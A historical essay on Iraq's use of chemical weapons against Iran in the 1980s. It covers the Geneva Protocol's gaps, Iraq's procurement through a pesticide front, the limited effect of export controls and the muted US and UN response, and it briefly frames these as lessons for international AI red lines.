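# Iraq's Chemical Weapons Use in the Iran–Iraq War, the Weak International Response, and What It Implies for AI Red Lines

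## The gas ban and the war that tested it

Between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, Iraq attacked Iranian soldiers, Iranian towns and its own Kurdish citizens with poison gas. It used mustard agent, an oily liquid that burns skin, eyes and lungs, and nerve agents, which can kill within minutes by paralysing breathing. Both countries belonged to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of such weapons in war. In March 1984 the members of the UN Security Council took note of the "unanimous conclusions" of UN specialists that chemical weapons had been used. Two years later another UN team named Iraqi forces as the user and found that the attacks were continuing on a more intense scale, according to an account on the legal database vLex. The Council's members condemned Iraq but imposed no penalty, and Iraq kept using gas until the last summer of the war.

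Iraq's use of gas was a confirmed breach of a ban in force, yet Iraq faced almost no penalty. People who now want governments to agree on red lines for AI (uses or behaviours of AI systems that no state may allow) have reason to study why. An AI red line could go unenforced in the same way if other states would rather not punish the state that crosses it.

### A one-page ban on use

Delegates to a conference on the arms trade signed the Protocol in Geneva on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force in February 1928. The text, reproduced in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925), fits on a page. The parties accept a prohibition on "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids and materials, extend it to bacteriological warfare, and "agree to be bound as between themselves". They also promise to persuade other states to join. Nearly everything else concerns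 signatures and ratifications. The Protocol provides for no inspectors, court or sanctions, and no clause settles who decides whether a party has broken the ban.

The Protocol bans only "use in war", so a state could develop, manufacture, buy and stockpile gas without breaching it. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces this gap to the conference itself. The American delegation had arrived with a proposal to restrict the export of poison gases, which would have left countries without a chemical industry unable to respond in kind to a neighbour that made its own. Many of the chemicals also had commercial uses, and Russia had stayed away and could not be bound. The Italian delegate, General de Marinis, argued that a ban on trade mattered far less than a ban on use and made little sense without one. The conference had no mandate to negotiate disarmament, so the delegates agreed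 on a ban on use that any state could join and left production to later talks.

In 1920, René Viviani, a French delegate to the League of Nations, thought it impossible to prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which he considered harder to control than the manufacture of guns. Iraq's case supports his view. Iraq seems to have made its mustard agent from thiodiglycol, which textile firms use as a solvent for dyes.

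The phrase "as between themselves" turned the Protocol into a contract among its parties. Zanders reads it to mean that a party attacked with gas may respond with gas, and that parties owe nothing under the treaty to states outside it, colonies or insurgent groups. The exclusion of insurgents mattered in Iraq, where Kurdish fighters had rebelled on and off for decades. In the 1980s the Protocol was still the main legal ban on gas. Most governments and lawyers now hold that the ban has become customary international law, which binds all states, including those that never signed, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dropped the contractual form altogether.

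### Iraq's reservation

Iran joined the protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931. Verdragenbank's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, the Dutch government's current list of parties, gives 5 November 1929 and 8 September 1931. An older Dutch list, in Tractatenblad's *Protocol nopens de chemische en bacteriologische oorlog* (1955), has both countries joining some months earlier in the same years. The discrepancy doesn't matter for a war half a century later, but it does matter that Iraq attached conditions when it joined and Iran did not.

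The older list prints Iraq's reservation in full. Iraq accepted the Protocol only towards states that had ratified or acceded to it. Iran had done so, so this condition never released Iraq from its obligations towards Iran. The reservation also freed Iraq from its obligations towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' forces, "do not respect the dispositions of the Protocol", which meant Iraq kept the right to use gas in retaliation but not to use it first.

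Britain, France and the Soviet Union had entered reservations in nearly the same words as Iraq's. In *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988*, a fact sheet for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Robinson and Goldblat (1984) count more than forty parties that made the ban depend on reciprocity. They conclude that these reservations had in essence made the Protocol a no-first-use treaty, and that even Iran, which had made no reservation, could therefore consider itself free to retaliate against Iraq in kind.

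Whether Iraq was in breach therefore depends on who used gas first. In 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, claimed that "Iran started its use". The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, treats the claim as a rationalisation and notes that Iraq usually made it after other states had condemned its attacks. The timing supports that reading. In March 1984, with a UN team already in Iran collecting evidence, an Iraqi corps commander was still swearing to foreign reporters that his side had used no chemical weapons. If Iraq had believed that Iran had released it from the ban, it would have had good reason to say so from the start.

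But the clause had a flaw that a government could exploit. Robinson and Goldblat point out that the Protocol does not require any international body to identify the violator, so Iran could claim a right of reprisal based on its own findings. Iraq could do the same. Because each belligerent could decide for itself whether it was released from the ban, a false accusation of first use would serve almost as well as a true one if enough governments found it convenient to leave the matter open. Iraq has never withdrawn the reservation, if the list kept by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, is current.

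### The precedent in Yemen

Other states had used gas between 1925 and Iraq's war with Iran. Italy used mustard agent in Ethiopia in 1936, and Japan used it in China. The case closest to Iraq's in time and place was in North Yemen, where Egypt sent an army in the 1960s to support the republican side in the civil war. Egyptian forces used mustard agent there, and Egypt faced no penalty for it.

Egypt had an arguable legal excuse. It had been a party to the Protocol since 1928, but Yemen did not join until 1971, so a lawyer could argue that the Protocol had never bound the two countries "as between themselves". The victims were also largely on the rebel side of a civil war, and it was doubtful whether the treaty applied to civil wars. Egypt hardly needed these arguments, because no government that could punish it made a serious attempt to do so.

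Robinson and Goldblat judge the record more favorably. They write that each use of gas since 1925 had met with indignation around the world, and that the decades since the First World War had been a time of relative restraint, for which the Protocol deserved much of the credit. Their best evidence is the Second World War, when the belligerents stockpiled mustard agent on the order of hundreds of thousands of tons and only Japan used it. But the armies in Europe also had good reason to fear retaliation, so it is hard to say how much the treaty restrained them. China, Ethiopia and the Yemeni royalists, who were all attacked with gas, could not retaliate in kind. It would be a guess to say that Baghdad studied the Yemen case, but the case showed that the consequence of using gas against an enemy that had none was indignation.

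Iraq's legal position was weaker than Egypt's had been, because Iraq and Iran had both been parties to the Geneva Protocol for about fifty years when they went to war.

### Sending experts to look

Until the end of 1982, there was no standing arrangement for investigating whether a state had broken the Protocol. The push for one came from a Cold War dispute unrelated to Iraq. The United States had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, and in 1980 the General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to have experts examine reports of chemical warfare. The UN General Assembly committee report *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1982) records that the experts could not state that the allegations had been proved, but also could not disregard "the circumstantial evidence suggestive of the possible use" of some toxic substance.

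France then introduced a draft on "provisional procedures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol", which became resolution 37/98 D. It let any member state bring information about a possible violation to the Secretary-General, who was to investigate with qualified experts and report promptly to all members. He was to keep lists of experts ready to travel at short notice and of laboratories able to test samples. The experts could collect evidence on site, with the cooperation of the countries concerned.

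The Assembly adopted the resolution on 13 December 1982 by 86 votes to 19, with 33 abstentions. The roll call in UN General Assembly's *Provisional procedures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva protocol* (1982) shows that the United States voted in favour. The Soviet Union and most of its allies voted against, unsurprisingly given the American accusations against them. Iraq abstained, and Iran, which would be the first to need the procedure, did not vote.

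This was a real but narrow gain. The Assembly asked for "the facts of the matter", but it did not expressly ask the experts for attribution, meaning a finding on which party had carried out an attack, and it attached no consequence to their findings. A state that expected unfavorable findings could also refuse them entry. The resolution was meant to last only until negotiators in Geneva finished a full chemical weapons treaty, which took another ten years.

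The legal footing stayed a little uncertain too. A group of consultants reported on the procedures in August 1983. When Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent the first team to Iran in March 1984, he cited the humanitarian principles of the Charter and the moral responsibilities of his office in his report to the United Nations. The Assembly restated his power to investigate in November 1987. The Security Council explicitly encouraged such investigations only in resolution 620, which UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* dates to 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire took effect.

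### Mustard, tabun and sarin

Iraq's chemical agents differ in how fast they act and how long they stay on the ground, and these differences explain much of how its army used them.

Mustard agent smells of garlic and evaporates slowly, leaving ground dangerous for many hours and sometimes days, even in warm weather. The vapour injures people who never touch the liquid. A soldier may notice nothing at first, because the blisters, blindness and lung damage develop some hours later. Mustard wounds far more people than it kills. Robinson and Goldblat put the gas casualties of the First World War at 1.3 million, of whom 90,000 died, and attribute about 70 per cent of the casualties to mustard. An army can use it to contaminate ground it does not need to cross, or to fill the enemy's hospitals.

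Tabun is a nerve agent that blocks cholinesterase, the enzyme that switches off the signal from nerve to muscle. The first symptoms, shrunken pupils and a tight chest, can appear almost at once. A lethal dose goes on to cause convulsions and paralysis. Tabun evaporates more slowly than mustard, so its military attraction is how quickly it acts. Robinson and Goldblat thought it might stop a massed infantry assault in mid-advance, at least when dropped in large bombs that burst in the air. They expected it to do little better than mustard against stationary troops in warm weather.

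Sarin belongs to the same family and is deadlier. It is harder to make, and it evaporates quickly, so an attacker can gas a position and send troops in fairly soon afterwards. Robinson and Goldblat compared the effect of a single aircraft armed with sarin to that of the Hiroshima bomb, though only against unprotected people.

Protection greatly reduces the harm from all three. A gas mask shields the eyes and lungs, but mustard and the liquid nerve agents also pass through the skin, so a soldier needs a suit, gloves and boots too. Few men can fight for long in those in the summer heat of southern Iraq, and many of the Iranian volunteers had no such equipment.

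### The war up to the summer of 1982

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Iran's revolution was a year and a half old, its new rulers had purged the officer corps, and Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, expected a short campaign. SIPRI's *The Iraq Iran War and the Arms Trade* (1984) attributes the decision to a misperception of Iran's military capability and will to defend itself. The advance stalled within months. Iran counter-attacked through 1981 and retook the port city of Khorramshahr in May 1982. By that summer Iraq had withdrawn from most of the land it had seized and was offering a ceasefire.

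Iran's leaders turned the offer down. They wanted Saddam Hussein gone and Iraq formally blamed for the war, and in July 1982 they sent their army across the border towards Basra, Iraq's second city. The decision prolonged the war by six years and changed how other governments saw it. Iraq had begun as the invader but was now defending its own territory, and the Arab monarchies of the Gulf faced the prospect of a victorious revolutionary Iran nearby. Few governments much liked Saddam Hussein, but many, including the United States, concluded that he must not lose.

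Iran, by contrast, had hardly any foreign supporters. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and with their government's backing they held 52 of its staff until January 1981. The United States broke off relations and stopped supplying the arms and spare parts that Iran's largely American-equipped forces depended on. Iran's relations with the UN Security Council were nearly as bad. Iran had defied the Council's calls to free the hostages, and when Iraq invaded, the Council asked both sides to stop fighting but did not ask Iraq to withdraw. Iran took this as proof of bias and largely stayed away from the Council's debates.

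Iran was short of aircraft and spare parts but had plenty of men, so its offensives after July 1982 sent large numbers of infantry, many of them lightly trained volunteers, against Iraqi earthworks and minefields. Iraq had a smaller population and could not trade losses at that rate for long. Massed in the open, mostly without masks or protective suits, the Iranian infantry were also a nearly ideal target for gas.

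## Iraq's first chemical attacks and its foreign suppliers, 1980–1984

Iraq had been trying to make poison gas for about eleven years when Iranian infantry crossed its border in July 1982. It had a small laboratory near Baghdad that could produce mustard agent, a half-built factory in the desert and many useful foreign contacts. A year later the factory was working, and Iraqi forces were using mustard against Iranian troops.

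### From laboratory to factory

Iraq's chemical weapons programme grew out of training in defence against gas. In the 1960s Iraq sent junior officers to the United States and the Soviet Union to study chemical warfare, according to *Al Muthanna Chemical Weapons Complex*, an annex to the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. The army then formed a Chemical Corps, whose official task was to protect troops. In 1971 the Corps opened a laboratory at Al-Rashad, on the edge of Baghdad, and its officers made small amounts of mustard and tabun there. The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) says that inspectors found no clear evidence of what Iraq intended at that stage, since an army also needs small amounts of live agent to calibrate detectors and test protective equipment.

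From 1974 Iraq's offensive intent is hard to doubt. The security services took over the laboratory through a new body, the Al-Hazen ibn al-Haitham Institute, which officially belonged to the ministry of higher education. A year later work began on four plants in the desert south of Samarra: one for mustard, one for the nerve agents tabun and sarin, and two for precursors, the chemicals from which the agents are made. Iraq later described the institute as the foundation of its offensive programme, according to UNMOVIC's *The Chemical Weapons Programme*, a history by the last UN inspection commission for Iraq.

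This first attempt failed in 1978, when the government abolished the institute and imprisoned some of its staff for scientific fraud, and work on the plants stopped. It is unclear how much gas the institute had made by then. Iraq declared only laboratory quantities, but the director of the later Samarra complex told inspectors that the institute had made five tonnes of mustard. Iraq also denied any continuity between the institute and the wartime programme, but former employees contradicted this in interviews. UNMOVIC agreed with the employees, because most of the Al-Rashad staff and equipment had passed to other organisations. Iraq therefore entered the war with trained chemists, workable methods, some uninstalled equipment and business relations with about 30 foreign organisations and companies.

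In June 1981, with the war going badly, the Ministry of Defence set up Project 922 to produce chemical weapons quickly and in quantity. Production began at Al-Rashad because the site already existed. It could make at most a few hundred kilograms of mustard a day, and workers filled the munitions by hand at remote sites. Meanwhile, construction resumed at Samarra. Two foreign companies delivered equipment for the mustard plant there in 1982, and it opened in 1983 with two reactors. The inspectors' wording leaves it unclear whether each reactor could make 750 kilograms a batch or whether that was their combined capacity. In 1984 engineers added two larger reactors, each able to make up to two tonnes a batch. The CIA's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program* (1990) dates the start of large-scale production to early 1983, which is consistent with the plant opening that year.

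Iraq took longer to produce tabun in quantity. Its researchers had made small amounts since 1982, but the nerve-agent plant opened in 1984 and produced tabun for only one month that year. Some agents were of poor quality throughout the war, and Iraq could not store them as a long-term reserve, but this mattered little because the army meant to use them almost immediately. By the end of 1984, Iraq had made hundreds of tons of chemical agents and supplied its forces with several thousand filled munitions.

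### Buying a weapons programme as a pesticide business

On 27 August 1981 Saddam Hussein signed a decree creating the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, a civilian name for Project 922. The Ministry of Justice printed the decree in its official bulletin. The establishment could import goods, sign contracts, borrow from banks and hire foreign experts. It answered to the Ministry of Defence on weapons and to the Ministry of Industries and Minerals on commercial products.

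Pesticide production gave Iraq good cover for buying what it needed to make chemical weapons. Making the pesticides of the period required much the same corrosion-resistant equipment as making mustard and nerve agents, and many of the same raw materials. Iraq's farms also needed pesticides, so an order for reactors or phosphorus compounds looked like ordinary business.

Iraq could not have built the programme from its own resources. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reports that about 95 per cent of the precursors and the vast majority of the processing equipment came from abroad, and that foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not as dedicated weapons plants. The inspectors counted more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 foreign bank branches, but those totals also cover Iraq's biological weapons and missiles,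 and include the years up to 1990. American intelligence estimated that the chemical programme cost about $200 million over the decade to 1985.

Anthony (2014), in *Exports of Dual-Use Chemicals to Syria*, notes that Iraq generally bought its chemicals on the open market and did not need traffickers. Until the mid-1980s an Iraqi agency would contact a supplier, sign a contract and pay through a bank, and the supplier would arrange the shipping. No international controls covered dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. More elaborate methods, such as front companies, chains of brokers and false certificates naming another country as the buyer, came mostly after governments began to object.

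The public record of who sold what is thin, partly because UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* deliberately leaves out the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals. The commission depended on governments for sensitive trade data, and they shared it only once they trusted the commission to keep it confidential. American analysts wrote in 1985 that Iraq had built its production with foreign, "particularly West European", help. The Week's *How Western companies sneakily sold chemical weapons components to Syria and Iraq* lists firms from West Germany, the Netherlands and more than a dozen other countries, and describes the West German companies as selling mainly goods and high technology. Because the list combines sales to Iraq, Libya and Syria, it is weak evidence about any particular delivery to Samarra.

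The best-documented supplier is the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat, because a court tried him. *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors* (Tucker, 2008) uses the court papers to reconstruct how he acted as a middleman for Iraq's purchases of precursors for mustard and nerve agents. Dutch judges convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. Prosecutors cited a 1992 letter in which Iraq's secret service praised him for selling "at a reasonable price compared to other offers" (OODA Loop, 2007). If the letter is accurate, Iraq had other sellers to choose from. The Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel also considers it established that two Dutch companies delivered chemicals that in all probability went into weapons, though a campaign group's finding carries less weight than a court judgment.

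Iraq got expertise from the Soviet Union and Egypt. Many Iraqi weapons scientists took doctorates at the Chemical Warfare Academy in Moscow between 1973 and 1979, according to the Wilson Center's *Part II*, from a series on captured Iraqi records. The same article calls Egyptian cooperation crucial, and Egypt had practical experience from its gas attacks in Yemen. Iraq paid Egypt $12 million for help producing and storing chemical agents, according to the Iraq Survey Group's report, as quoted by Israel National News. The inspectors' plan of the Samarra site labels the bunkers for filled munitions "Egyptian store".

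According to the inspectors, some suppliers knew what they were selling and others did not, and individual contracts support this. In the early 1980s, one foreign company tested rocket warheads for Iraq that were designed to hold a liquid about as dense as mustard agent, along with artillery shells filled with a harmless substitute for a chemical agent. It then sold Iraq parts for 50,000 shells and 25,000 rockets. It's hard to see how that company could have believed it was supplying a pesticide business. Another foreign firm pulled out of building a plant at Samarra because Iraq had not told it what the plant would make. Iraq had to finish the work itself, with poor results.

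Besides causing delays, Iraq's secrecy sometimes left it with unsuitable equipment. In 1984 it bought a distillation plant to purify alcohol for making tabun. The supplier had designed the plant for alcohol containing at most 2 per cent water, but Iraq's contained 5 per cent, and the plant never worked as intended. UNMOVIC suspects that Iraq had again given its supplier too little detail.

*Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, shows that in November 1983 the State Department noted that Iraq had become able to use chemical weapons "with the essential assistance of foreign firms". Washington tightened its export controls several months later.

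### The first attacks

Iran dates the first Iraqi gas attack to January 1981, less than four months into the war, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. A mustard attack at that point seems unlikely, because Iraq did not launch Project 922 until five months later and inspectors had no information about any earlier attempt to put agent into munitions. It is still possible, though, because the old institute may have made five tonnes of mustard, which would have been enough for a small attack. Iranian soldiers may also have encountered tear gas, which untrained troops could easily mistake for something worse.

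Iraq's own statements provide evidence that it used chemical weapons in 1981 and 1982, before the usual starting date of 1983. Iraq told UN inspectors that its forces had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in combat between 1981 and 1988. It had produced an unknown but probably small number of these in the first two years. UNMOVIC also writes that Iraqi forces used the early mustard from Al-Rashad in battle, and one of the first independent news reports of gas appeared in August 1982. However, the Wilson Center's *Part I* dates Iraq's declared use of 1,800 tons of mustard, 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin to the years from 1983 to 1988. Inspectors could not fully check Iraq's declarations about any of these years because, according to Iraq, it had destroyed many of its records.

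The CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1986) gives a later and more orderly sequence, in which Iraq used tear gas several times in 1982 and a limited amount of mustard in northern Iraq in August 1983. That November it used mustard on a much larger scale, causing several hundred Iranian casualties and helping to stop an attack. American reports from that autumn described "almost daily" use of chemical weapons, so August and November were probably peaks in a longer series of attacks.

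On 17 March 1984, while the first UN team was still in Iran, Iraq used tabun. The CIA called this the first use anywhere of a nerve agent in a conventional battle. According to a report reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the CIA reported the same month that Iraq was using nerve agents on the front near Basra and would probably have militarily significant amounts of them by late autumn.

Former Iraqi commanders add little certainty on dates. Nizar al-Khazraji, a former army chief of staff who later defected, thought that gas was first used in 1984, which is certainly too late. He also believed that Iraq used it first. Saddam Hussein, however, told visiting American senators in 1990 that Iraq had thought of making chemical weapons against Iran only after Iran used them at Khorramshahr. The city saw no fighting before the autumn of 1980, and Iraq had started building its mustard and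 nerve-agent plants in 1975, so whatever happened there cannot explain why Iraq had the plants.

Iraq probably experimented with small amounts of mustard gas in 1981 and 1982, but the first use that American intelligence could establish with confidence seems to have been in August 1983.

### Gas against massed infantry

CIA analysts described gas as a "force multiplier" that would make up for Iran's advantage in numbers, and Iraq's leaders seem to have seen it the same way. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein believed that chemical weapons had proven effective against a larger enemy and had saved Iraq in this war. In February 1984, as Iraq waited for another Iranian offensive, its military warned the invaders that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide".

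Iraq used gas on the leading Iranian troops to disrupt the start of an attack, then on concentrations at the front and in the rear. Mustard acts too slowly to stop a charge already under way, but it could disable some of the troops waiting to follow, and it left Iran with hundreds of wounded to move and treat at once. The CIA thought this strain on evacuation and medical care was an important part of the gas's effect.

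Iraq used chemical weapons poorly at first. Its main weapon was the aerial bomb, and pilots who feared ground fire released their bombs from 3,000 to 4,000 metres, too high to place them accurately. They sometimes attacked when the wind was blowing towards Iraqi lines, or in daylight, when the Iranians were alert. In these years Iraq used gas almost entirely to defend its lines, and Iran tended to make its big advances in the rainy season, which forced Iraq to use gas in poor weather. Until 1986, only the highest level of government could authorise the use of chemical weapons, so commanders could not easily fit gas into their battle plans.

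The November 1983 attack had worked. Iraq now had a weapon that could help stop an Iranian offensive and a factory that could make more of it. The foreign trade that kept the factory running was still almost unrestricted.

### Export controls, 1984–1986

On 3 March 1984 the State Department stopped an American company from shipping 22,000 pounds (about ten tonnes) of phosphorous fluoride, a chemical weapons precursor, to Iraq. The US government told its diplomats in Baghdad to protest and to warn Iraq that it would block any further attempts to buy such materials in the United States. Two days later it publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas, and later in March it tightened controls on precursors for both Iraq and Iran. Battle attributes the new controls to intelligence and press reports that Iraq's precursors were coming from Western countries.

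Other governments introduced export licences for some chemicals the same year, after the UN experts had confirmed that gas was in use. Buyers could avoid one country's controls by ordering from another, so in 1985 a number of exporting countries began to coordinate their rules through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that Australia convened. Each member still wrote and enforced its own law. Members began with chemicals and added production equipment later in the decade.

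In a January 1985 report, which Nelson quotes in the Iran Times, the CIA predicted that the embargoes would slow Iraq and raise its costs but "probably will not halt Iraq's progress". That August, US intelligence agencies jointly judged controls on precursors and equipment "largely ineffective" at slowing the spread of chemical weapons, using Iraq as their main example (CIA, *Implications of Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, 1985).

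The estimate illustrates the difficulty with two chemicals. One was a direct precursor of sarin with almost no civilian use. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the European Economic Community all controlled it, but the analysts knew of no company in the United States or Western Europe that produced it, so the controls had little trade to block. The other was phosphorus oxychloride, a precursor of tabun also used for pesticides, plastics and hydraulic fluids. It was under the same governments' controls, but eleven known plants in the United States and Western Europe exported thousands of tons of it a year. A country could also easily make its own from phosphorus trichloride, which was under no export control.

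Iraq responded to the export controls by finding new sellers and disguising the final user on its orders. When the embargo began to affect production, Iraq switched to other manufacturing processes and looked for ways to make the precursors and equipment itself. Construction of three precursor plants began near Habbaniyah in 1984, the year the controls began. Diplomacy also failed to close the gaps. When the United States asked one Middle Eastern government to stop supplying Iraq, and hinted that Congress might hold up the country's aid, its defence minister denied having a chemical weapons programme and ended the discussion.

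By November 1986 the CIA had concluded that the embargoes had probably slowed Iraq's programme somewhat and made it more expensive, but had not curtailed it and probably would not. The main reason it gave was that most "production equipment is in place".

Equipment matters so much because a country can use a reactor for years after buying it. Before the purchase, a government can delay the whole project by refusing to sell the reactor, especially if few firms can build one. Afterwards the buyer needs only chemicals. Many companies make those, small changes in the process allow substitutes, and a buyer with oil revenue can pay a premium to whoever is still willing to sell. Nobody can take back the training and experience either. According to the 1985 estimate, once production has begun, the power to slow a programme through trade restrictions "may exist for only a short period".

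The best times to intervene were 1975, when Iraq first ordered equipment for Samarra, and 1982, when foreign companies delivered the reactors for the mustard gas plant. Governments imposed export controls in 1984 in response to confirmed use, when Iraq already had a working factory. The order was also unhelpful, because they controlled chemicals before equipment.

Iraq's own account complicates the CIA's verdict. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq acknowledged after the 1991 Gulf War that export controls had significantly affected its programme in the late 1980s, when it ran short of precursors and equipment. Buying through brokers raised its costs considerably, but Iraq still obtained more than 1,000 tons of precursors this way, including several hundred tons of one key chemical on a single false certificate. It also bought extra quantities of some items to build up a reserve.

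The CIA wrote in 1990 that Iraq had little difficulty finding raw materials during the war, and estimated that by the war's end it could make about 1,000 tons each of mustard and nerve agent a year. That estimate may be too high, since Iraq declared producing only about 3,850 tons from 1981 to 1991. But Iraq's shortages did not stop it from using far more gas in 1988 than in 1984. The controls probably limited what Iraq could make in the last years of the war, though no one can say by how much. They would very likely have achieved more in 1982.

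## Iran's complaint to the United Nations and the reply of March 1984

On 28 October 1983, Iran asked Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar to send a second mission to look at damage to civilian areas, after a first in May. On 3 November it added to that request its first complaint to the United Nations about poison gas. In *Letter Dated 3 November 1983 from the Permanent Representative*, Iran's ambassador, Rajaie-Khorassani (1983), wrote that Iraq had used chemical weapons "on numerous occasions and in various sectors of the front", and asked that the mission examine the medical and military evidence.

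In *Letter Dated 9 November 1983 from the Permanent Representative* (1983), Iran's ambassador reported that his office held shrapnel from two artillery shells fired near Piranshahr in late October, and sand from where they burst. Six soldiers about 500 metres away had fallen ill, although the men there had put on gas masks. Their symptoms, including burning throats, coughing and streaming eyes, could have come from several agents, perhaps even tear gas, so the obvious next step was a laboratory test. The ambassador offered to let any expert chosen by the Secretary-General inspect the samples. The Secretary-General's later account of these months mentions no such inspection.

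Four months passed before experts left for Iran. The Secretary-General first consulted Iraq, according to his note to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984). Iraq replied that the Council's newly adopted resolution 540, which called for an end to attacks on civilian targets and for further mediation, should be carried out as a whole. Iran had rejected that resolution. The Secretary-General then proposed a single mission to hear both sides' positions on the war and examine civilian damage, including the type of munitions used. The General Assembly's 1982 resolution let him investigate on information from one member state, but he had made the question of gas part of a wider mission for which he sought both governments' agreement. In the meantime, Iran sent 15 more letters about gas, by its own count in the UN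 Security Council's *Annex to the letter dated 30 July 2002* (2002).

### What Washington knew

The United States already knew the complaint was true. On 1 November, two days before Iran's letter, State Department officials told Secretary of State George Shultz that they had further confirmation of Iraq's "almost daily" use of gas, according to documents collected by Battle. They planned to add the subject to the agenda of a National Security Council meeting that would also consider ways of helping Iraq. In a background cable later that month, officials dated Iraq's use of lethal agents to October 1982, ten months earlier than the CIA's later chronology, and mentioned recent attacks on Kurdish insurgents.

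Until then the department had confined itself to "close monitoring", citing American neutrality, the sensitivity of its sources and "the low probability of achieving desired results". Neutrality was the weakest of these reasons. In an October 1983 memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Iran-Iraq War* (1983), officials acknowledged that American policy had "progressively favored Iraq" since Iranian troops crossed the border in the summer of 1982. They also warned that Iranian pressure could cause Iraq's political collapse within a year.

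In draft cables of November, officials wrote that Iran's public complaint provided "both an opening and the necessity" to raise Iraq's use of chemical weapons in Baghdad. They wanted to deter further use and prepared a case that appealed partly to Iraq's own interests, arguing that gas gave Iran "a powerful propaganda tool" at a time when Iran had little international sympathy.

The protest was gentle. In a cable quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet, the State Department told American diplomats to assure Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz that they did not want "a confrontational exchange" and were not lending support to "the views of others". The department also wanted to speak early to avoid "unpleasantly surprising Iraq" with any criticism it might later have to make in public.

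On 26 November, five days after officials sent the draft protest to their superiors, President Reagan signed the White House's *U.S. Policy Toward the Iran-Iraq War* (1983), a one-page directive about oil that does not mention chemical weapons. Reagan ordered consultations with allies and the Gulf states on protecting shipping and oil facilities, gave priority to military access in the region, and committed the United States to keeping the Strait of Hormuz open.

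Nearly four weeks after the "almost daily" memorandum, Reagan set out American policy on the war without any condition about gas. His directive dealt with consultations about shipping, so the omission doesn't show that he approved of Iraq's use of gas or that nobody had raised it with him.

### Rumsfeld's first visit

In December Reagan sent Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary then running the drug company G.D. Searle, to Baghdad as his special envoy. Iraq had broken off diplomatic relations with the United States in 1967, and both governments wanted to restore them. According to Rumsfeld's talking points, Washington would regard any major reversal for Iraq as "a strategic defeat for the West".

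On 20 December he spent 90 minutes with Saddam Hussein. They discussed Iran, Syria, Lebanon, terrorism and new pipelines for Iraqi oil. The detailed American notes contain no reference to chemical weapons.

Rumsfeld raised chemical weapons with Tariq Aziz in a separate meeting of two and a half hours. He said that the United States was willing to do more for Iraq but that certain things made this difficult, "citing the use of chemical weapons, possible escalation in the Gulf, and human rights". Then he moved on to other subjects. Aziz could infer that Iraq's use of gas was an inconvenience to its supporters in Washington. At least according to the published summaries, Rumsfeld did not say that American help would stop if the attacks continued.

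In a 2002 CNN interview, Rumsfeld said he had "cautioned" Saddam Hussein about chemical weapons. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Documents Show Embrace of Saddam Hussein in Early 1980s* (2003) contrasts this with the cable on their meeting. Rumsfeld may have been thinking of his talk with Aziz, who could be expected to report it to Saddam.

Hiltermann argues in *Who Minded Iraqi Mustard Gas in 1983* that Rumsfeld may have signalled that the United States would ignore Iraq's use of gas. That is possible, but the American notes can't establish how Saddam understood the omission. American diplomats in Baghdad reported that the Iraqi leadership was "extremely pleased" with the visit, but it would have had reason to be pleased whatever it concluded about gas.

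### The condemnation of 5 March

Iran began a large offensive on 16 February 1984. That day its foreign minister told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Iraq had made at least 49 chemical attacks, with 109 documented deaths. According to Robinson and Goldblat, Iran reported at least 14 more attacks and more than 2,200 additional wounded over the next 31 days. These figures were Iran's own, but foreign doctors could now see some of the evidence, because Iran had sent casualties to hospitals in several European countries and Japan. On 7 March the International Committee of the Red Cross announced that 160 wounded men in Tehran appeared to have suffered from prohibited substances.

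The United States had condemned Iraq two days earlier. It declared that Iraq had used lethal chemical weapons and that there could be "no justification for their use by any country", as quoted in the Iran Times. In the same statement it criticised Iran's "intransigent refusal" to give up its aim of removing the Iraqi government. A State Department memorandum of the same date concerned the sale of 2,000 heavy trucks to Iraq, which the department had not opposed. When a congressional aide asked whether the trucks were for military use, an official replied that "we presumed that this was Iraq's intention, and had not asked".

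American diplomats in Baghdad reported that the Iraqis seemed "stunned". Ismet Kittani, a senior Iraqi foreign ministry official, complained to them, but less about the substance of the announcement than about its timing and manner, according to Byrne (2003), in *Saddam Hussein*. Kittani visited Washington in mid-March. Under Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger told him that the condemnation was not a "pro-Iranian/anti-Iraqi gesture" and that the United States would keep trying to prevent an Iranian victory. Eagleburger also mentioned that he had spoken to the chairman of the Export-Import Bank about financing projects in Iraq. Shultz dropped in briefly to reinforce the message.

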